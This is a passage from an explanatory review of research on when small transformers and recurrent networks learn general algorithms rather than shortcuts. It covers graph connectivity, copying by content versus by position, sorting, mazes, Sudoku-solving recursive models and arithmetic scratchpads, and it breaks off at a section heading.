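The first term, which Ye and colleagues call the algorithmic channel, is a power of $A$, so it follows the edges. The second is the heuristic channel, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, counting the node itself. It gives a pair of nodes a high score if both have many neighbours, whether or not any route joins them.

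The heuristic is a reasonable guess for random graphs because they often have one large connected group and a few small ones, and nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to the large group. But it fails on some simple graphs, such as one made up of a four-node chain, a–b–c–d, and a separate triangle, e–f–g.

| Pair | Connected? | Routes of three moves (algorithmic) | Product of neighbour counts (heuristic) |
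|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | Yes | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| e and f | Yes | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| b and e | No | 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The heuristic gives the unconnected pair b and e a higher score than the connected pair a and d, so no cutoff can get both right. No cutoff works on the two-chain test either. All the inner nodes have two neighbours, so a pair in the same chain gets the same score as a pair split between the chains.

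### Two phases of training

During training, the network turns a pair's score $z$ into a probability that the two nodes are connected, $p = 1 - e^{-\alpha z}$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number. Whether the heuristic channel then grows or shrinks depends on a sum over all pairs of nodes, averaged over the training graphs:

$$\text{push on the heuristic} \;\propto \sum_{\text{connected pairs}} \frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,D_{ij} \;-\! \sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}} D_{ij}$$

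$D_{ij}$ is how much a slightly stronger heuristic would raise the pair's score. The heuristic strengthens if the sum of $D_{ij}$ over all pairs is positive and weakens if it is negative.

The fraction multiplying the connected pairs explains how training proceeds. It is 9 when the network gives a connected pair a probability of 0.1, 1 at 0.5, and about 0.01 at 0.99, while unconnected pairs always have a weight of 1.

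At first the network gives nearly every pair a low probability, so the connected pairs dominate the sum. Any change that raises scores helps, so both channels grow. In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs, this first phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. It ends when the network is confident about pairs that are close together. The fractions for those pairs are then near zero, while the unconnected pairs still count against the heuristic as much as before.

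What happens in the second phase depends on which graphs the training set contains. Training on disconnected graphs with short distances penalizes the heuristic, because the algorithmic channel already handles all their connected pairs and the heuristic adds only false links between the separate parts.

Connected graphs with distances beyond the network's capacity strengthen the heuristic. The algorithmic channel gives the distant pairs a score of zero, so only the heuristic can raise their score. If such a pair has a probability of 0.01, its fraction is 99, so it pushes the heuristic up as hard as 99 unconnected pairs push it down, provided $D_{ij}$ is the same for all of them.

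Connected graphs with short distances have little effect by this stage. Training on them strengthens both channels until the network has learned their pairs, and it never weakens the heuristic, because these graphs contain no unconnected pairs. A training set of only these graphs would be useless for teaching connectivity, since a network could get every pair right by always answering "connected".

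Once the heuristic is gone, strengthening the algorithmic channel never increases the loss, so the loss does not push training to remove that channel. Weight decay pushes the heuristic further towards zero, and Ye and colleagues show that this would decide the outcome if the data strengthened and weakened the heuristic equally.

### Removing the examples that are too hard

This account suggests removing the hardest examples from the training set. Ye and colleagues first tried this on the one-layer network, which has a capacity of 3, and measured each channel's share of the size of the network's weights. When the network trained on unrestricted random graphs, the heuristic's share rose and then fell, but the finished network still mixed the heuristic with the algorithm. When no training graph had a distance above 3, the heuristic never became established, and the algorithm's share rose to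 nearly 100%.

They then repeated the original experiment with the standard two-layer transformer and removed every training graph with a distance above 9. The network learned to solve the two-chain graphs and did better on the two cliques, even though the training examples were still random graphs that looked nothing like the tests.

Removing too many graphs from training also caused failures. When Ye and colleagues trained the one-layer network only on graphs with distances of at most 2, it handled short chains but failed on chains one step longer, although these were within its capacity. With a limit of 4, which let in some graphs it could not solve, it struggled on both. The best limit was 3, exactly the network's capacity, and it worked for a fairly wide range of edge probabilities.

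The filter doesn't have to be perfect. Another experiment mixed a varying share of over-long graphs back into the training set. With a small share, the network still solved every two-chain test, as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than about 90% of its weights. The theory doesn't give a maximum safe share.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why a few such graphs do little harm. Suppose the algorithmic channel has already dealt with all the pairs within reach and the heuristic raises all the others equally. If there are $c$ connected pairs out of reach and $u$ unconnected pairs, the push on the heuristic reaches zero when

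$$p = \frac{c}{c+u}$$

With one out-of-reach pair for every 99 unconnected ones, the heuristic settles at a probability of 1%, far too low to make the model wrongly answer "connected". With equal numbers of each, it settles at 50%. The real heuristic favours nodes with many neighbours, so it could cause errors on pairs of those nodes at a lower proportion of out-of-reach pairs than these figures suggest.

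Over-long examples are evidently one cause of the shortcut but not the only one. A path through 20 nodes has at most 19 edges, while three layers can cover 27. The original training set therefore contained no over-long graphs for a network with three or more layers, yet adding layers did not fix the failures on chains and cliques. Ye and colleagues infer from their experiments that a network also needs examples right at its capacity, which 20-node graphs can't provide for three layers. But the one-layer network trained on distances up to 2 did at least learn to handle those distances, whereas the deeper networks failed on chains with distances no greater than 9, which random 20-node graphs sometimes contain.

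### What the theory assumes

The proofs about training cover the Disentangled Transformer, with non-negative weights that already have the two-channel form when training starts. They also assume a particular loss function, at least some disconnected graphs, and training on the average over all random graphs instead of on a sample.

The theorem also has a more important condition. The heuristic disappears if, when training settles, the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones. The theorem doesn't prove that a given mix of graphs will meet this condition. The mathematics shows which way each kind of graph pushes, and the evidence that these pushes decide the outcome comes from the experiments.

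The experiments support the simplification. Networks that started from random, unrestricted weights moved close to the two-channel form, and standard transformers responded to the change in training data as the theory predicted.

Other studies of graphs have also needed carefully chosen training examples. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained transformers to find a route to a goal through one-way edges. It used graphs designed so that heuristics didn't help, not only random ones, and spread the number of steps a network had to look ahead evenly across them. Ye and colleagues note that the task was still harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew.

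Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer that writes down each move learns depth-first search when its training data is suitably chosen. Depth-first search follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries the next. The trained network can search graphs it has never seen. Its training examples treat all node numbers alike, so it can't use any particular number as a clue.

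### Copying by content or by position

Training on disconnected graphs weakens the heuristic because it gives wrong answers on them. Variety in the training data can also weaken a shortcut that is right on every training example.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied this with a copying task. In each sequence, a special trigger token appears twice among random filler tokens. The same token, the answer, follows the trigger both times, and the network has to predict it the second time. In training, there were always as many fillers before the first trigger as between the first appearance of the answer and the second trigger. With three fillers in each gap, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer first appears at position 5, and the second trigger is at position 9.

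A network can solve this by content, looking back for the earlier trigger and copying the token after it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. The network can also use position. If the second trigger is at position $T$, the answer is always at position $(T+1)/2$, which is 5 when $T$ is 9. Both methods are right on every training sequence, however large the gaps are. You can tell them apart only with test sequences in which the two gaps differ.

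The positional shortcut fits every training example, but the network has to learn a separate link for each length, such as from position 9 to position 5, from 11 to 6, and from 13 to 7. Searching for the trigger by content is the same operation at every length. If the gaps vary, each positional link is therefore trained on only a fraction of the sequences, while every sequence trains the content search.

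Kawata and colleagues measure the variety with what they call the max-sum ratio. If a share $q_\ell$ of the training sequences has gaps of $\ell$ fillers, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}$$

The top of the fraction reflects the strongest positional link and the bottom reflects the search by content. Each share is divided by $\ell$ because an untrained network attends equally to every position, so a single token in a long sequence has less influence on what the network learns. A low ratio means high variety. These values follow from the formula:

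| Gaps in the training sequences | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 6, equally often | 0.41 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 0.27 |
| 13 to 18, equally often | 0.20 |
| 1 to 6, longer gaps more often in proportion to their length | 0.17 |

They prove that the ratio determines which method the network learns. Below one threshold, the network copies correctly for every pair of gaps that fits within its maximum length, equal or not. Above a second, higher threshold, it fails on some sequences. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, so with ten times as many triggers, the ratio has to be about ten times lower to guarantee correct copying. The thresholds depend on the number of triggers because the network learns to search for each trigger separately, whereas all the triggers share the positional links.

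Longer sequences help, but they take more computation. If computation grows with the square of the gap and the ratio must not exceed one divided by the number of triggers, the mix that needs the least computation includes each gap in proportion to its length. For four triggers, 10% of sequences would have gaps of 1, 20% gaps of 2, 30% gaps of 3 and 40% gaps of 4. A mix with equal shares of every gap from 1 up to some maximum needs much more computation, because the maximum has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers.

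The theorem applies to a one-layer network after a single large update to each of its two sets of weights. The network's input at each position also includes the previous token, which makes the task easier. Kawata and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on the same task. Training on more varied gaps again improved copying on unequal gaps and reduced positional errors, though the change was more gradual than in the one-layer network. When the gaps in training varied little, the networks often output the token at position $(T+1)/2$, as the shortcut would, which is good evidence for the explanation.

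*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also found a sharp threshold in the variety of the data. A transformer switched abruptly to a general solution with an induction head when variety was above the threshold, and otherwise went on to memorize. The evidence suggests that the outcome depends on how quickly each mechanism forms, much as the delay in grokking does.

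### Combinations missing from the training data

A training set can also lack examples of part of a rule. Whether the network infers that part correctly depends on how strongly the remaining examples constrain it.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested this with pairs of operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network receives five numbers and must find which two operations turn the first three into the fourth. If the first four are 11, 13, 10 and 14, the answer is XOR followed by OR. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever exactly one of them has a 1, so 11 and 13 give 6. OR writes a 1 wherever at least one of them does, so 6 and 10 give 14. The network then applies the same operations with the fifth number in place of the third.

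The seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. For each pair, Gray trained a network on the other 48 and tested it on the one left out. The networks always reached 88% to 94% accuracy on the pairs they saw. Their accuracy on the missing pair varied far more, from 9% to 73%, with an average of 42%. For example, it was 73% for XOR followed by OR and 28% for a right shift followed by XOR.

Gray's explanation is that the training examples constrain some missing pairs less than others. A right shift drops the last binary digit, so 6 and 7 both become 3. Because this loses information, a network can represent the operation slightly wrongly and still do well on the training problems. The hardest pairs combined two very similar operations, such as AND and OR, so the network had less information to tell them apart.

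This comparison is suggestive, but the operations it compares may differ in other ways too. Nor does it show that the training data lacked the necessary information. A simple program that estimated a table for each operation from the visible problems, and then tried every pair, got 99.8% on a right shift followed by XOR. The program was written to treat each operation as working the same way in every pair, while the network could do well in training without fully learning that.

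A second experiment gives better evidence, because Gray changed only how much of one rule was hidden. As in the Rule 90 task, the network had to predict a row of cells that changes step by step, but here each cell's next value depended on five cells, which can form 32 patterns. Gray hid some of these patterns by never checking the network's prediction of the next value for them during training. But the network predicted four steps in a row, so a wrong value for a hidden pattern led to errors in later cells that were checked.

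With 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, all ten networks learned the missing values, and their average accuracy on them was 99.8%. With 16 hidden, none did, and the average was 55%. Under another rule, the networks still averaged 97% with 24 patterns hidden, so the failure does not always begin at half. When the networks predicted only one step at a time, so that a wrong value did not affect later steps, they did no better on hidden patterns than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

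The network that never saw a carry cross a join could still handle such carries, perhaps because the other carries in its training data required most of the same rule.

### How far easy examples have to reach

Easy examples can favour the general procedure if they extend to the limit of what the network can compute and include cases where the shortcut fails. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives theoretical support for the first condition. It proves that a transformer will be right on long inputs if its behaviour on the shorter inputs it trained on can simulate its internal behaviour on the long ones. The required length of the training inputs depends on the task, and more complex tasks need richer data.

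Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the length of training examples trades off against their number. Below a certain length, two networks that follow different rules may give the same answers on every input that short, so adding more short examples can't help distinguish them. Just above that length, some inputs do reveal the difference, but they are rare.

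Suppose the difference between two rules shows only after ten particular events in a string, and each new symbol has a one-in-two chance of being the next event. The probability that a string shows the difference is 1/1,024 for 10 symbols, 15% for 15 symbols, and 59% for 20 symbols. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 symbols therefore produces as many strings that show the difference as using about 600 times as many 10-symbol strings. Beyond 20 symbols, extra length adds little, and adding more examples helps more.

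Experiments by Henry and colleagues support this prediction, but their guarantees are hard to apply in practice. The guarantees cover transformers that receive no information about position, and assume an idealized form of training. For a network with the size and vocabulary of a language model, a guarantee would require a length far too great to be useful.

When people supervise AI systems, training examples are often limited to problems people can label, and that limit has no particular connection to what the network can compute. If those problems are all well below the network's capacity, it may end up like the network that trained on distances up to 2 and failed at 3. If some exceed its capacity, training may favor a shortcut. For graph connectivity, the number of layers gives the right limit. There is no such simple formula for language models on the problems people care about, and a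 range that suits one model may be too easy or too hard for another.

The second condition is easier to meet with small examples, provided someone knows what the shortcut is. Two separate triangles have only six nodes, but training on them already penalises a network for linking nodes just because they have many neighbours. Similarly, 7 + 5 is enough to catch the pupil who never saw a carry, but no number of one-digit sums would test a cascading carry.

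## How starting weights and repeated layers change the solution

Two networks with the same design can train on the same examples, in the same order, and still learn different procedures because they start from different random weights. The design also affects what a network learns. The $3^L$-edge limit for graphs applied to networks with a fixed number of layers, but a network that repeats its layers can take more steps on harder problems.

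### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. After reading a list, the network writes the numbers from smallest to largest. At each step it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. In principle, one attention layer is enough for this. The researchers gave each layer a single attention head and left out all position information, which would have tied the networks to lists of the training length.

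The training lists were random and practically never repeated, so the networks could not memorize them. All the trained networks sorted lists of 16 perfectly. But when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly while others got almost every list wrong. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first kind of network single-stage and the second kind two-stage.

Two-stage networks stayed almost perfect on longer lists, while single-stage networks did not. The longest test lists contained every number in the network's vocabulary. Neither solution can go beyond those numbers, because the network has no symbols for any others, just as the circles for addition only work within a fixed range.

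### Why longer lists are harder

Lists of different whole numbers become more crowded as they get longer. If a list has $K$ numbers chosen from 1 to $N$, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

The table uses $N = 256$. The two columns of probabilities are calculations that are not in the paper.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Next number is exactly one higher | Next three numbers are all consecutive |
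|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A network that trains on 16 numbers can therefore do badly on runs of consecutive numbers and lose almost no training accuracy. Gatmiry and colleagues found that single-stage networks fail on such runs, even in short lists. In one test, they trained networks on lists of 32 numbers and then gave them 32 consecutive numbers in random order. Single-stage networks got 89% of the next numbers right, and two-stage networks got all of them. The adder that could move a carry only two columns had the same kind of flaw.

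The difference seems to come from how precisely the networks pick the next number. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the numbers in the list. In a single-stage network, most of the weight usually goes to the correct next number, but several larger numbers also get some, and the researchers think later parts of the network choose among these candidates. About 3.6 numbers get more than 4% of the weight in lists of the training length, and 8.7 do in lists eight times as long. In the first layer of a two-stage network, only about 1.5 and 3.1 numbers do, respectively.

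Without the second attention layer, most two-stage networks still predict the next number correctly when it is exactly one higher, but they fail when the gap is large. The first layer can therefore specialize in close numbers.

The first layer also seems to narrow the range that the second layer has to search. Gatmiry and colleagues made the first layer attend to a number of their choice while the network searched for the number after 250. The second layer's attention usually landed between 250 and the chosen number, and it moved up as they chose larger numbers, until it levelled off near 300. This pattern broke down when the chosen number was very close to 250, which is the usual situation in long lists. In those lists, narrowing the range probably matters less than the first layer's ability to tell close numbers apart.

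### Choosing a solution through the starting weights

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose which solution a network would learn by making one layer's random starting weights slightly larger. They trained 100 networks for each setting, on numbers up to 128.

| Typical size of starting weights, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Networks that became two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
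| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

A layer with larger starting weights may learn first because it also gets larger updates early in training. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything useful, the errors that would have trained the second layer disappear. Steering networks through their starting weights had a small drawback. Some networks whose second layer started with larger weights came to rely too heavily on that layer and did worse on long lists than other two-stage networks.

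The difficulty of the task and the size of the network also affected which solution networks learned. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the input numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Every network was two-stage when the running state held 32 numbers, but none was when it held 80. Extra capacity therefore made the single-stage solution, which fails on long lists, more common.

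Extra layers helped only with suitable starting weights. When all layers had starting weights of the same scale, none of the 50 four-layer networks relied on the first attention layer alone. When the later layers had smaller starting weights, 14 of the 50 relied on it alone, and those 14 failed on longer lists.

### When the simpler solution generalizes better

Simple solutions are often expected to generalize better than complicated ones, which was true for finding the smallest number in a list but not for sorting. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the minimum of 16 numbers, this time allowing repeats. Again, some networks used both attention layers and others used only one, but here the networks that used only one did better on longer lists.

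The two-stage networks went wrong when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. A possible reason is that repeats compete for attention together. If the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of a larger number has a score of $a_2$, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies combined only if

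$$a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

The third task was to give change by always using the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with more types of coin, although many networks fell between the two extremes.

So to identify the general solution, you need to know which inputs a solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common as the problems grow. You can't identify it from training accuracy or simplicity.

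Networks can sort longer lists correctly without using two stages. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, every network in one experiment was single-stage, yet all of them succeeded on longer lists, as did one-layer networks with two heads. The failure on longer lists therefore comes from sorting with only one head. Language models have many heads in each layer, so this split may not occur in them. The researchers leave open whether starting weights determine which solution larger models learn from natural data.

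### Do separate runs learn the same computation?

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports that separately trained networks share the same underlying computation. The method looks for a small set of directions in a network's internal state that carries everything needed for the task. Keeping only this core should preserve the network's accuracy, and removing it should reduce accuracy to chance.

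In the simplest experiment, three transformers learned to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol's probability depended only on the previous one. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each network's 64-dimensional state contained a three-dimensional core, and the cores held nearly identical information in different coordinates.

This is mostly consistent with the sorting result. With four symbols, every possible case appears many times in training, so there are no rare inputs on which two accurate networks could differ. The sorting networks could differ on runs of close numbers because those hardly ever appeared in training.

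Schiffman's three networks for addition modulo 53 all added by rotation, but they used different circles. Whether this counts as one solution depends on how detailed the description is, as it does for Clock and Pizza, a pair of solutions to a single task.

Three runs could also miss a less common solution. If 26% of networks learn one solution and 74% another, as in the sorting experiment, three runs will all produce the same one 42% of the time.

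Schiffman also found a shared core in six pretrained language models. A single direction controlled whether a model used a singular or plural verb, and reversing it made the models choose the wrong form. This is good evidence that separately trained models can converge on the same computation outside small artificial tasks. They don't always converge, as the sorting experiment shows, and Schiffman's result doesn't show that they would agree on unusual inputs.

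### Running the same layers for longer

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks that apply one block of layers repeatedly. The input goes through an initial layer $p$, then $m$ times through the block $r$, and finally through output layers $h$:

$$f(x; m) = h\big(r^m(p(x))\big)$$

Because every pass uses the same weights, you can increase $m$ after training without adding weights. Each layer combines only neighbouring parts of the input, so information travels a limited distance in one pass, and a longer path through a maze needs more passes.

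One of their tasks was to report, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For 1011, the answer is 1101. They trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on 40-bit and 44-bit strings. With 11 passes, a network with a repeated block got 35% of the 40-bit strings right, compared with 23% for an ordinary network of the same depth. With more passes, its accuracy on the longer strings rose above 90%. Its outputs for the early bits settled first, followed by those further along the string.

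Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 passes solved about half of the 13 × 13 test mazes when run for 20 passes and more than 70% when run for 25.

But too many passes made these networks worse, a problem researchers call overthinking. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) made two changes to prevent it.

The researchers fed the original problem back into the block at every pass. In the earlier design, the network received the maze only once, and small errors in its internal state could gradually corrupt its record of the walls. With the maze available at every pass, the network can correct such errors. When the researchers replaced its internal state halfway through with one from a different maze, the network recovered and solved the maze it was being shown.

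They also changed the training loss so that the network could not rely on how many passes it had made. In each training step, they picked two random numbers, $n$ and $k$, with a total of at most 30. The network ran for $n$ passes, then for $k$ more, and training adjusted the weights only for its work in the last $k$. Since $n$ kept changing, the network had to learn to improve a partial solution from wherever it started. They combined this progressive loss with the ordinary loss after all 30 passes:

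$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{30 passes}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{progressive}}$$

The best value of $\alpha$ varied from 1 for bit strings to only 0.01 for mazes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Both changes | Without progressive loss | Without re-feeding the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 512 bits | 97% | About the same, with twice as many passes | Almost none |
| 9 × 9 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | 97% | 83% | Almost none |

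The networks also solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes, and most of the failures had only one wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues show solved 801 × 801 mazes, which took 20,000 passes. These increases in size are much larger than most of the transformers described so far can handle.

### Mazes with loops

None of those mazes had loops, so there was only one route between any two points, and the start was always at a dead end. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested the network from Bansal and colleagues on mazes that broke these patterns.

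With 3,000 passes, the network solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 × 99. But accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start could have several open neighbours. Loops also reduced accuracy sharply, and passes beyond the first 30 didn't help.

The network's mistakes on mazes with loops suggest that it had learned dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly blocks off every dead end except the start and the goal until none are left. This leaves only the correct route in a maze without loops, but when a maze has loops, they remain too because they contain no dead ends. Knutson and colleagues tested the network on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops, and its output was identical to that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of them, including many cases where both were wrong.

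The network's behaviour doesn't fully match dead-end filling. It often failed on mazes where the start has several open neighbours, which dead-end filling can still solve because it fills in the wrong branches. Unlike failures caused by carry mistakes, these failures did not become more common as the problems grew.

Whether the network learned a general algorithm therefore depends on how you define the task. Dead-end filling is a general algorithm for mazes of any size that have no loops, but if the task includes mazes with loops, it is a shortcut that happened to fit the training set.

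Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Even a few loops in the training data greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match them to a known method. This may be because the network has to compare the lengths of different routes when there are loops, which makes the task harder. Variety in the training data removed a shortcut in the copying task described earlier, but here it also seems to have removed a method that worked at any size.

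Separate runs can differ here too. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with re-feeding on 9 × 9 mazes, without the progressive loss. All solved nearly every 13 × 13 maze, but on 31 × 31 mazes one run was nearly perfect and another levelled off at 48%. Adding the progressive loss reduced the variation between runs, but average accuracy was 75%, well below what Bansal and colleagues reported for larger mazes. The method therefore seems sensitive to other details of training.

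Tran and colleagues got above 99% with a second network that scored how well each proposed solution fitted the maze. This kept the first network from losing solutions it had already found. The ordinary network reached the right answer at some point in 52% of a sample of 31 × 31 mazes, but still had it at the end in only 44%.

### Small recursive models for hard puzzles

In 2025, researchers applied the same idea to harder puzzles. The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM) has 27 million weights and repeats two blocks, one of which updates more often than the other. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. TRM solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of most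 large language models at the time.

These scores don't show that the models learned a procedure that also works on larger or harder problems. A Sudoku always has 81 cells, and the usual benchmark trains and tests on puzzles of similar difficulty. When Tran and colleagues trained a TRM on Sudokus with 20% of the cells blank, it solved 96% of puzzles with 30% blank, 78% with 40% blank and only 32% with 50% blank. Doubling the number of passes raised the 32% by less than half a percentage point.

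Having two separate blocks does not matter much in the HRM. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a transformer with one repeated block did slightly better than the HRM on Sudoku, while a transformer that made only a single pass did much worse. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced the TRM's two internal states and nested loops with one state and one repeated update, which improved its Sudoku accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

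### Sudokus with one blank cell

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the HRM, which can solve very hard Sudokus, sometimes failed on a puzzle with one blank cell. On other easy puzzles, it found the answer within a few passes and then changed it to a wrong one.

They trace this to its training set, which contained only very hard puzzles. Training also treated each pass as a separate attempt at the whole solution, so the model got little practice at finishing a nearly complete grid or leaving a complete one alone. Adding an easier copy of each puzzle, with some blanks filled in, removed these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. The progressive loss gives a network similar practice by making it continue from its own partial solutions.

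Ren and Liu argue that the HRM guesses more than it reasons. Averaged over many puzzles, its error falls smoothly with each pass. But on a single hard puzzle, the error often stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero almost at once. Sometimes the model instead settles on a wrong grid that breaks only a few Sudoku rules.

Renaming the digits in a Sudoku, for example by swapping every 3 with every 7, doesn't change its logic, so a general algorithm would solve both versions. But the HRM often solved only one. Voting among the answers to nine renamed versions raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and a vote among copies of the model saved at different points in training raised it to 96.9%.

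Rodrigues and Kang describe the HRM differently, as gradually refining a solution while taking the puzzle's rules into account. Their evidence for steady improvement on Sudoku comes mostly from averages over many puzzles, which would also look smooth if each puzzle were solved suddenly at a different pass. They found no simple set of internal features behind the process. Probes could detect whether a row, column or box broke the rules with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions those probes used did no more damage than removing random ones.

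A model can also give a wrong answer because it was stopped before it finished. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 passes instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59% to 88% in one version and from 74% to 92% in the other. In the first version, puzzles solved after the usual limit typically took 62 passes, and the model kept nearly all of its solutions once it found them.

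Krishna and colleagues also found that the model's internal state usually changed more at the pass that solved the puzzle than at any earlier pass, and then settled. This fits the sudden solutions that Ren and Liu saw. The puzzles that remained unsolved were no harder than the others by the usual ratings, which is also more consistent with a search that sometimes gets stuck than with a fixed procedure that needs more steps for harder puzzles.

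### Tracing errors back through the passes

Repeating a block gives a model more steps, but training still determines what the block does. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* with an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives several digits and a result, and must find which operations (+, −, × or ÷) connect them. All the results in training were between 0 and 101. They tested the model on new combinations of digits, some with results in that range and others from 102 to 201.

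The block ran in nested loops, with four outer rounds of two inner updates each. The researchers varied only how far back through these loops the training algorithm traced an error when it adjusted the weights. This setting doesn't change what a trained network can compute.

| Where training traced errors | Results from 0 to 101 | Results from 102 to 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Last inner update in each of the last three outer rounds | 99.6% | 17.9% |
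| Both inner updates in each of the last two outer rounds | 96.3% | 71.2% |

Someone choosing between these two models by accuracy on familiar results would pick the one that did much worse on larger results. The researchers trained only one network for each setting, all with the same random seed, so other starting weights might give a different ranking.

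## How written steps and number format make the procedure learnable

Whether the recursive networks above could handle larger results depended on how far back training traced their errors. The layout of a problem can have just as large an effect. It changes how much a network has to work out before it writes each digit, even though the task stays the same.

### What each digit of a sum depends on

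In the earlier example, 147 + 255 = 402, a language model normally writes the 4 first, and the 4 depends on all six input digits. If the model writes the answer backwards, as 2, 0, 4, it can also use the digits it has already written.

| Digit of the answer | Needed in ordinary order | Needed with the last digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (units) | 7, 5 | 7, 5 |
| 0 (tens) | 4, 5, 7, 5 | 4, 5, 7, 5 and the written 2 |
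| 4 (hundreds) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 and the written 0 |

In the reversed order, five digits are always enough to determine the next one. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so they send a carry to the hundreds only if they receive one from the ones. The model has already written 0 in the tens column, where it would have written 9 without an incoming carry, so a carry must have come in and gone on to the hundreds. The one-digit lookahead rule can't determine the carry in this case. When two 30-digit numbers are added, the leading digit can depend on all 60 input digits in the ordinary order, but five digits are still enough in the reversed order.

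Reversing the digits doesn't help a network find which digits to add together. The two digits of a column are about 30 positions apart in a 30-digit sum but three apart in a three-digit sum, and Shintani's networks failed when a leading zero shifted everything by one place. One remedy is to mark the columns, for instance by giving all units digits one position label and all tens digits another. The network can then search for a label instead of counting positions. Another remedy is a scratchpad, where the network writes intermediate results before it answers.

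*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) credits scratchpads to Nye and colleagues in 2021. It also describes later work in which transformers with about 10 million weights learned addition and subtraction with the help of reversed digits and some training on ordinary text. According to Izzo and colleagues, Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers failed on longer versions of some reasoning tasks unless they used certain scratchpad prompts. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) estimates that scratchpads and column-aware position codes raised the length of multiplication problems networks could handle from at most the training length to two or three times that length.

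Column marks can also help a language model that has finished training. *A model of errors in transformers* reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. The prompt included an instruction to first write each number as a polynomial, which turns 7,869 into $7x^3 + 8x^2 + 6x + 9$ and marks each digit's place with a power of $x$. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt.

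Scratchpads can speed up learning a great deal. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a small transformer learned to add four numbers after writing out the columns, as in this example:

$$123 + 456 + 789 + 321 = 100(1+4+7+3) + 10(2+5+8+2) + 1(3+6+9+1) = 1689$$

This cut the training the network needed from about 60,000 steps to 10,000, and a longer format with an extra stage for combining the columns cut it to 1,000. But neither format led the network to learn the digits from right to left, the order used in schoolbook addition. With the format shown here, it learned the high digits first, as it had without a scratchpad.

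### Why ordinary training fails on four-digit products

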